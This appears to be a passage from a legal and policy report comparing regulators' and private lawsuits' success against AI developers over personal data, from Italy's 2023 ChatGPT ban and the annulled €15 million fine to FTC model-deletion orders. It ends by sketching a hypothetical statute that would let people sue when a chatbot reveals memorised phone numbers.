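Regulators can order a company to stop rather than accept money. They should be judged by the same measures as private lawsuits: what developers changed, how quickly, and whether the changes lasted. The best-documented case is Italy's three-year dispute with OpenAI.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment information. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the Garante also objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data and lacked a sufficient legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in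 Italy.

Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, lists the authority's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of them. The table compares the conditions with what the company had done by 28 April, when the service returned.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI had done by 28 April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Explain its use of data before people sign up | Expanded its privacy policy and linked to it from the sign-up page |
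| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Cited its legitimate interest instead |
| Let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT | Put an objection form online, and another for keeping chats out of training |
| Let people correct false information about them, or erase it if correction was impossible | Offered erasure and said that it could not yet correct errors |
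| Ask users' age at once, and verify it by 30 September | Asked users' age; had still to build a verification system |
| Run a publicity campaign by 15 May | Had still to run it |

None of the American privacy suits against AI companies has changed a product as quickly as the Italian ban changed ChatGPT, or left such good evidence of why the company acted. OpenAI's steps match a numbered set of demands with a deadline, and it could not reopen in Italy until it had taken them. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI also gave the extra information to people across Europe and, in some cases, elsewhere. The Garante may deserve less credit for the setting that lets users keep their chats out of training. OpenAI released it worldwide three days before the service returned to Italy, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said it came from months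 of work and not from the ban.

The Garante won the public more information and choice, but its list did not require OpenAI to remove personal data before training or to test what its models had memorised. ThePrint reported that people using the objection form had to give detailed personal information, including prompts showing that OpenAI had processed their data. Fernando, the Spanish engineer, would have found it hard to supply such prompts, because he never saw the ones that led strangers to his number.

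### A fine that a court annulled

Nineteen months after the ban, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak, had identified no legal basis before it began training, had explained its practices badly, had no means of verifying users' age, and had never run the campaign due in May 2023.

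OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The reasoning, published in May, showed that Judge Damiana Colla had decided only the first ground, which was whether the Garante had the power to act.

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that processes data across several countries normally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main or only European establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could pursue it. On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's only European establishment. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks earlier and did not decide it until November.

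The Garante had sent Ireland its file on the continuing breaches but argued that it could still punish those that ended before February 2024. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) rejected this distinction. Judge Colla relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in Europe before a final decision. The opinion says that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, and she took "mainly" to mean that it could also arise with finished ones. She also thought it illogical to examine the nature of a breach to decide who may examine it. Other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. She ordered each side to bear its own costs because the questions were new.

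The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. The Garante can appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. An appeal was still only a possibility in early June, according to PPC Land (2026), and there seem to be no later reports of one.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged breaches. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish DPC to take them up. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt this in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), because the DPC's authority comes from OpenAI's presence in Ireland, which began after the conduct. In their example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no European establishment, is under investigation by a dozen authorities. If it opened an office and had it recognised a month before the first fine,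 every pending case would fall, and perhaps no country could punish its past conduct.

Their worry is most convincing for a breach that ended on a known date, such as the failure to report the leak within 72 hours. Training is harder to classify, because OpenAI kept using models built on the same data. If they are right, opening a subsidiary at the right moment works like a change to the terms of service, in that it lowers the chance of paying (q in the economic model) without changing the training data. But a company can do this only once, because afterwards it has a lead authority.

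The ruling does not affect private claims. The GDPR lets people sue in the country where they live, wherever the company has its office, so an Italian whose conversation titles leaked could still claim compensation in Italy. They would have to prove damage, and the award might be about €100.

### Ireland, Meta and X

The DPC supervises most of the large American technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Dublin. Its record of collecting fines is poor. According to the privacy group noyb, as quoted by PPC Land, the DPC has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against major companies, with billions of euros still under appeal. In January 2025 an EU court ruled that the DPC should have investigated a complaint that noyb filed against Meta in May 2018.

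The DPC has achieved more when it has intervened early. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The pause lasted nearly a year, during which the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for its opinion on when a model counts as anonymous. By the time Meta began training in May 2025, it had added clearer notices, a better objection form, removal of identifying details from the data, and output filtering, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

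Developers apply two of these measures to the data and the model, so the DPC got closer to the source of the problem than the Garante had. By the time German claimants challenged the same training in court, the DPC had already obtained the safeguards that helped Meta win in Cologne.

Outsiders can't check how thoroughly Meta removed identifying details, and its filter does not cover downloaded copies of its models. The delay also held back a product trained on local posts. Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead in the United Kingdom, which has almost the same data protection law, so European users waited about eight months longer. The delay was a net loss only if the safeguards were worth less than having the product sooner.

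The DPC dealt with X more abruptly. In August 2024 it applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, the first time a lead authority had used this power over AI. X agreed within days to suspend the training, and the case ended in September when X made the commitment permanent. But the commitment covered only posts X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The case did not settle whether X could train Grok on Europeans' public posts, and the DPC opened an inquiry into the practice in April 2025.

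### False answers and foreign chatbots

noyb has also filed complaints about what chatbots say. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI said it could not correct the date without blocking everything else about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Dublin, where it was still open in March 2025. That month noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed this with his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. He had no need to prove financial loss or wide publicity, as he would in many American courts. By the time of the complaint ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb wanted an order making OpenAI change the model itself.

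Authorities have moved faster against companies with fewer users or no European office. The Garante blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and the block was still in place in March 2026. It fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. Radiocor's *AI* reports that in July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 over its privacy notice, a late risk assessment and weak protection for children. Blocking DeepSeek's app does little about its models, which anyone can download.

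South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had DeepSeek suspend new downloads in February 2025. In April it found that the company had sent users' prompts to another Chinese firm without consent, and told it to delete them. Downloads resumed the same month. A recommendation the commission made a year earlier bears more directly on memorisation. The commission had found that large developers did not do enough to remove details such as national identity numbers before training. It offered them a list, which a private claimant could hardly have supplied, of pages that exposed Koreans' data so that they could exclude those pages.

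Larger penalties remain possible. Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy’s €805 million fine over user photos* reports that in November 2026 the Garante gave Meta 60 days to change a Facebook feature that had accessed Android users' photos and videos without their consent. This case does not concern a language model, and Meta will appeal. Courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that European authorities have announced since 2018. In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine. It agreed that Amazon had broken the law but held that the regulator had not properly considered whether the company was at fault.

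### Orders to delete models

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete both the data they obtained improperly and the models they built with it. No private claimant has yet won this remedy against a chatbot developer.

| Company and date | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | The photo app used customers' pictures for face recognition without proper consent, and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts | Those pictures, and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos |
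| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its diet app for children collected data without parents' permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it; WW also paid $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and the algorithms built on them; it also may not use face recognition for security for five years |

A deletion order takes away what the company gained, which damages may not. Anthropic destroyed its pirated books but kept the models it had trained, and Clearview AI's settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union left its database of faces in place. The threat of deletion can also be a strong incentive. If replacing a model would cost a developer $200 million, even a 2% chance of a deletion order would justify spending up to $4 million on precautions, nearly three times what WW paid.

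The companies in the table could do without their models, which were trained on data that the FTC could identify. A judge or commissioner would hesitate to destroy a chatbot with a billion users over a few thousand unlawful training pages. The legal basis is also narrow, since the FTC relies mainly on laws against unfair or deceptive practices and on the law protecting children's data. A developer that trains on chats after promising not to would be an obvious target, but OpenAI and Google never promised Fernando anything. According to King and colleagues, the FTC had taken no privacy action against a large language model developer by September 2025.

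The FTC has since become less likely to take such action. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. His AI Action Plan that July called for a review of the FTC's past orders to remove those that unduly burden AI innovation, and in December the commission cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. The FTC has still pursued concerns about children, and in September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about how their companion chatbots affect young users.

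### Eight states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general have brought some cases in this area. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, and all are pending.

Privacy is secondary in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI. The main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they encouraged violence, suicide and delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. The states also allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to identify which users were children. Montana, for one, brings this claim under its state privacy law. The harms Bernard and Hendrix describe do not include a chatbot giving out a stranger's address or working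 out who wrote an anonymous post. If the states win on children's data, OpenAI might have to verify ages and leave some chats out of training, which would reduce memorisation of what children type but not of information about them on the web. OpenAI replies that it has built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

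Suits of this kind can be expensive for the defendant. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach has won $942 million from Meta. It adds that seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 action against Meta.

### Private suits and regulators side by side

The table gives one example for each entry. Several don't involve language models, because neither regulators nor claimants have brought many cases about what models reveal.

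| | Private suits | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | A judge made OpenAI give news publishers 20 million conversations, two years into their case | The Garante had OpenAI's written answers seven weeks after its ban |
| Speed | In the Epstein survivors' suit, the judge will not consider class status until 18 months after it began | OpenAI changed ChatGPT in four weeks, though the fine took 19 months |
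| Remedies | Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion and kept its models | The FTC made Everalbum delete its models |
| Independence from politics | Illinois users pursued Facebook from 2015 to 2021, under three presidents | The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr after a White House plan called for a review |
| Capacity | Claimants have filed more than 1,500 suits under Illinois's biometric law since 2018 | European authorities imposed a fine in 1.3% of their GDPR cases from 2018 to 2023 |
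| Reach over inferences | None of the fourteen American privacy suits against AI companies challenges a model's working out a personal fact | California's attorney general says consumers may see the inferences a business has drawn about them, but only public authorities can enforce this |

Regulators have done best before or soon after a product's launch, when a company wants permission to operate and has not yet built its business on the disputed practice. Meta had not started training, and OpenAI wanted to reopen in Italy. For both, complying cost less than the market was worth. Private claimants have done best when the facts are fixed and the law sets the sum per person, which is why authors and truck drivers won more than people harmed by chatbots.

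Regulators and private plaintiffs differ less in the evidence they can obtain than it seems. A regulator can demand answers without showing that anyone was injured, which would spare Fernando the hardest part of a lawsuit. But the company's own staff write those answers, whereas the publishers' experts could search the conversations and found enough to accuse OpenAI of withholding material. A regulator with the right specialists could do the same, and Shavell's argument for regulation where victims rarely discover the harm depends on regulators doing so.

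The two capacity figures measure different things. Most of the Illinois suits concerned time clocks, so their number is weak evidence of how many lawyers would take the case of one person whose phone number leaked. Most people who complain to a European authority never see a fine. For a single small leak, neither a lawsuit nor a complaint usually produces a result.

Politics can affect regulators in quieter ways than a change of president. In September 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney as a data protection commissioner. She had worked for Meta for almost eight years, at one point running public policy for Facebook in Ireland, and noyb called her a lobbyist. Her experience may also help the DPC understand the companies it supervises. The DPC's interventions against Meta and X came before she arrived, so they don't show how it will act now.

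### The worst cases

The annulled fine is the worst result for regulators. The Garante spent three years on OpenAI and ended up with no fine, no ruling on the law and no publicity campaign. It did get some changes, which OpenAI made in 2023 to have the service reopened and which the annulment did not affect. The rule on which the Garante lost was also unclear enough for the judge to divide the legal costs. Legislators could fix that rule by letting the first authority finish a case about conduct that ended before the company set up in the EU. Texas is harder to excuse, because its attorney general left its biometric law unused for more than a decade when nothing in the law prevented an earlier case. Its later settlement with Meta does not help people whose faces companies scanned in the meantime.

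In a private class action against Clearview, the lead lawyers replaced clients who wanted to restrict the company with others who would accept a share in it as a settlement. No regulator has a financial reason to do that. But an appeal court threw out the approval of the settlement, and a separate suit by the ACLU had already closed Clearview's database to private customers. Regulators did no better at stopping the company from collecting photos of people's faces. The Garante fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, but Clearview denies that EU law applies to it, and its database kept growing.

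## How could a right to sue be designed to reach training, unlearning and filtering?

Private claimants and regulators have struggled with chatbots partly because the laws they rely on were written for other problems. Legislators have since passed little that is better suited. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counts 49 privacy proposals in the US Congress by September 2026, two of which had become law. Neither deals with chatbots that give out phone numbers or addresses. The boldest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025. The table lists it with the other most relevant laws and bills.

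| Law or bill | Who could sue, and over what | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (US, 2022) | Individuals, with many limits | House committee approved it 53–2; it never reached a floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act (US, 2024) | Individuals, with many limits | House committee cancelled its vote in June 2024 |
| H.121 (Vermont, 2024) | Individuals, over sensitive data held by data brokers and large companies | Governor vetoed it; the state Senate did not override him |
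| My Health My Data Act (Washington, 2023) | People injured in their business or property by misuse of health data | In force |
| Private Attorneys General Act (California, 2004) | Workers, for penalties that go mostly to the state | In force; amended in 2024 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (US, 2025) | Individuals, over use of their data without consent | Pending in the Senate |
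| AI LEAD Act (US, 2025) | People harmed by defective AI products | Pending in the Senate |
| SECURE Data Act (US, 2026) | Nobody; public authorities enforce it | Pending in the House |
| AI Liability Directive (EU, proposed 2022) | People suing over AI under national law, with easier proof | European Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU, 2024) | People injured by defective products, including software | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

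Any bill still pending in Congress will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Fixed damages and proof

A fixed sum per person helps someone who can't prove how much harm a leaked phone number caused her. Washington's act doesn't provide one. Claimants sue under the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to business or property, so distress alone is not enough.

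Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a successful plaintiff would receive the greatest of their actual loss, three times the profit made from their data, or $1,000. They could also recover punitive damages and legal fees. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2367 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill covers inferred data, the use of data to train generative AI, and outputs substantially derived from a person's data. It would therefore cover attribute inference, which most laws do not.

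But the bill penalises using data without consent, however carefully the developer then handles it. A developer that scraped the details of 100 million Americans for training could owe $100 billion at the minimum rate, even if it used differential privacy, filtered the model's outputs or later unlearned the data.

A right to sue over disclosure would reward those protections, but the victim would have to prove where the answer came from. A legislature could help by requiring courts to presume, once a set test was met, that the model had memorised the detail unless the developer proved otherwise. The test could use the matched comparison that researchers have proposed. No legislature seems to have enacted such a rule for personal data, but the EU has come close twice. One attempt was the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to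 disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the provider's fault caused the system's output. The Commission dropped the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The Product Liability Directive has similar tools. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive is weak on privacy because it compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Someone whose phone number was exposed might have a claim if a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder after months of calls, but not for the exposure or the nuisance alone.

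The AI LEAD Act defines harm more broadly, to include emotional distress and damage to reputation. It would let people sue in federal court over an unsafe design, so a victim could point to a competitor's chatbot that refused the same request. The Act sets no fixed sum for damages, and the victim would still need expert evidence about the design.

A duty to keep records of training data would make a presumption fairer, because an honest developer could rebut it by searching the data. A developer with no records would lose, which would reverse the present incentive, because missing records now usually hurt the claimant.

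### Fees and arbitration

A fixed $1,000 would still not pay for a lawyer. Fee-shifting solves this by making a losing company pay the claimant's legal costs, as Illinois's biometric law and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both do. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's panel discussion *Private Rights of Action in Data Policy Settlements* (2022), Andrew Kingman, a lawyer who represents a business coalition, pointed out that American law generally lacks Europe's loser-pays rule, which deters weak suits. But making losing claimants pay too would also deter strong suits, since few people would risk paying a large developer's legal bill over a phone number.

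A ban on arbitration clauses and class action waivers would mainly help users whose own chats leaked. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would void both kinds of clause. A state can't easily do the same, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides conflicting state law. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic notes that California's privacy act forbids companies to make consumers waive their rights, including the right to a representative action. California had a similar rule in labour law, but in *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022) the US Supreme Court held that an employer could still send a worker's own claim to arbitration.

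### Time to fix the breach

A cure period lets a company avoid a suit by fixing the problem. The 2022 federal bill allowed 45 days, according to The Record's *Why an Illinois law is at the center of Congress' debate*. A cure period protects companies that made an honest mistake, and victims may get the problem fixed quickly without a lawyer.

But like any later fix that cancels liability, it can remove the reason to be careful before release, and it doesn't help people who never discover that the chatbot gives out their number. California's privacy act deals with a version of the first problem by not counting security improvements made after a data breach as a cure for that breach, so the company can still owe damages.

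### Credit for audited precautions

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it took specified precautions. It could cover effective precautions that a court can't see for itself, because an auditor with access to the training code could check a claim of differential privacy.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer for a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. His plan is aimed mainly at physical harm and loss of property. It might protect a developer whose chatbot helped a stalker, but not one whose chatbot gave a private person's number to a customer looking for a car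 wash, because that customer didn't misuse the model.

According to Mondaq's *Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill SECURE Data Act Introduced by House Republicans*, the Act would presume that companies comply with the law, unless someone proved otherwise, if they follow an approved code of conduct overseen by an independent organisation. Any improvement in training data would depend on whether the overseers tested models or only read policies.

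California's labour law offers a less generous version. Since 2024, an employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before a complaint generally owes at most 15% of the usual penalty, and one that does so within 60 days afterwards owes at most 30%. A similar rule for AI would reward early precautions more than late ones, while still leaving developers liable for part of the penalty.

### Who brings the case

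California's Private Attorneys General Act lets a worker sue for penalties on the state's behalf after notifying a state agency, which can take over the case. Since 2024 the state has received 65% of the penalties and the affected workers 35%. This kind of lawsuit suits harms that are small for each person, because the penalty does not depend on anyone's loss. A privacy version could let one victim sue over a fault that affected thousands, though under the 2024 amendments a worker can normally sue only over violations they also suffered themselves.

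The 2022 federal bill also required many claimants to notify regulators first. A stricter rule would allow suits only after a regulator had found a breach. Victims could then rely on evidence they could never have obtained themselves, but their cases would depend on the regulator's speed and success. If Italians had needed the Garante's decision against OpenAI to sue, the Rome court's annulment of that decision would have ended their suits.

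In Europe, approved organisations can bring representative actions without waiting for a regulator. They could also afford to test a chatbot on behalf of thousands of people, most of whom don't know that it gives out their details.

### One phone number under two laws

Suppose strangers keep calling Dana, a nurse in Ohio, because a chatbot gives out her mobile number.

Under present law, she would start by collecting screenshots from the callers. The calls are probably a concrete injury, which would give her standing. Finding a legal claim is harder. No federal or Ohio statute gives her a fixed sum. A court may decide that a phone number isn't a private fact, or that answers to individual users aren't wide publicity. Negligence law rarely compensates distress without physical injury. If the number came from a live web page, the developer would invoke Section 230. She would need discovery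 to show that it came from training, and she gets discovery only if her claim survives a motion to dismiss. If she won, she might recover the cost of a new number and a modest sum for distress. The developer would probably block her number when she complained, and would have no reason to check anyone else's.

Now suppose that Ohio had a statute with these terms, invented for illustration:

- After written notice, the developer has 30 days to stop the chatbot from giving out the number, whether it came from memory, a web page or a guess.
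- An independent tester switches off web search and asks for the number 1,000 times in varied wording, giving Dana's name, job and town but none of the digits. The tester does the same for 99 similar people whose numbers were not in the training data.
- If Dana's number comes out at least ten times, and more often than any of the others' numbers do, the court presumes that the model memorised it. The developer can rebut this by searching its training data.
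- If the presumption stands, the developer owes Dana $500 and her legal fees, even if it has fixed the problem.
- If the number still appears after 30 days, it owes her $5,000.

Dana would need only a screenshot, her notice and the test result. The test could be wrong, because a model that knew the first six digits of local numbers would guess the other four correctly for about one person in 10,000. If the model repeated the same guess each time, that person would pass the test. Such people are also more likely than others to complain, since strangers call them, so the developer must be able to rebut the presumption. The developer would still have a duty to block a number that the model had guessed by luck.

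Whether the statute improved training would depend on small details. Suppose the model would meet the statute's test for 10,000 people, but only 200 of them complain. Each complaint costs the developer $500 plus $2,000 in legal fees. Cleaning the data before training would cost $300,000 and prevent 80% of the leaks.

| Design | What the developer owes without cleaning | What cleaning saves |
|---|---|---|
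| Present law | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| The statute, but a fix within 30 days cancels the $500 and fees | $0 | $0 |
| The statute as described | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| The statute, with an approved organisation suing for all 10,000 | $5 million, plus its fees | At least $4 million |

The developer cleans its data only in the last two cases. Even in the third case, its expected liability is $50 per exposed person, which is probably less than the harm that months of unwanted calls do to someone who gets them.

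A filter would satisfy the duty to fix Dana's number in a hosted chatbot, and that may be enough for her. For a model that anyone can download, the tester would have to examine the published weights, including compressed versions, without a filter. Unlearning would count only if the number stayed hidden in those tests. The statute would not help someone like Fernleaf, whose identity a model infers from her posts, because there would be no stored detail to test. She would need a separate duty, such as a duty to refuse requests to identify pseudonymous people.

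### Objections

Technology companies' most common objection is the cost of litigation. Kingman argued that lawyers use vague rules to "leverage literally millions of dollars in eDiscovery costs" and force settlements. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) makes a similar complaint about baseless suits. The Record reports that ITIF, a Washington think tank, receives funding from Facebook, Google and Clearview AI. Discovery is still expensive, though, and a fixed test would cut the cost for both sides. Dana's test requires 100,000 short answers, which would cost $100 at a tenth of a cent each, plus the tester's time.

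Regulators may turn down good cases for lack of staff, especially cases about a single phone number. An ITIF writer argued that the suits regulators decline to bring are probably meritless, but Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that even the state attorneys general with privacy departments have only a couple of lawyers in them.

Small developers have a stronger complaint, because a start-up that builds on someone else's model can't clean the training data. It should be responsible only for filtering, and the company that trained the model should be responsible for memorisation. Exempting small companies altogether would leave people unable to sue when those companies' chatbots expose their personal information. The 2022 bill protected some very small companies, and Vermont's covered only data brokers and companies with data on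 many people. Vermont's right to sue would also have expired after two years unless renewed. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill despite these limits, partly because he thought the right to sue would make the state hostile to business.

Developers of downloadable models can't fully meet the duty, because they can't recall copies after Dana complains. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added risks. A legislature could require developers to pass the extraction test on a sample of people before release and to exclude reported numbers from later versions, without penalising them for old copies. Some developers might still stop publishing models, which would be a loss to researchers, who have learned most of what they know about memorisation from open models.

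The last objection is that liability discourages developers from testing their models, because a test that finds phone numbers creates evidence against them. The statute could keep a developer's own tests out of court if the developer promptly fixed the leaks they found, though this might also hide leaks that had already hurt people. Presuming memorisation when training records are missing would discourage developers from destroying them, but keeping all the training data means keeping the personal details in it. A developer could instead keep an index of phone numbers scrambled with a secret key, which would let it check whether Dana's number was in the training data without storing a readable list.

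### Federal bills that would override the states

Federal law might override a state law that created such a right to sue. According to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, the act would broadly override state privacy laws, and it contains no right to sue. The Illinois and Washington rights to sue could both be at risk. StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act* reports that a House subcommittee split along party lines over the bill in June 2026. The congress.wiki's *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would also override many state rules and bar private suits.

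Congress has also tried to override state laws on AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a five-year pause on them from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach similar language to a defence bill failed (Fisher Phillips, *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thinks its sweeping override would make it harmful as written. The override might reach a statute like Dana's, depending on how the final text defines an AI law.

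The Congress that takes office in January 2027 may want stricter rules, but they would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The 2022 bill won support from both parties by combining a limited right to sue with a partial override of state law. The SECURE Data Act drops the right to sue and broadens the override. Under this bill, Dana could ask a company to delete her data, but if it refused, only the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could enforce her request. They would first have to give the company at least 45 days to comply (Hunton, *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*).
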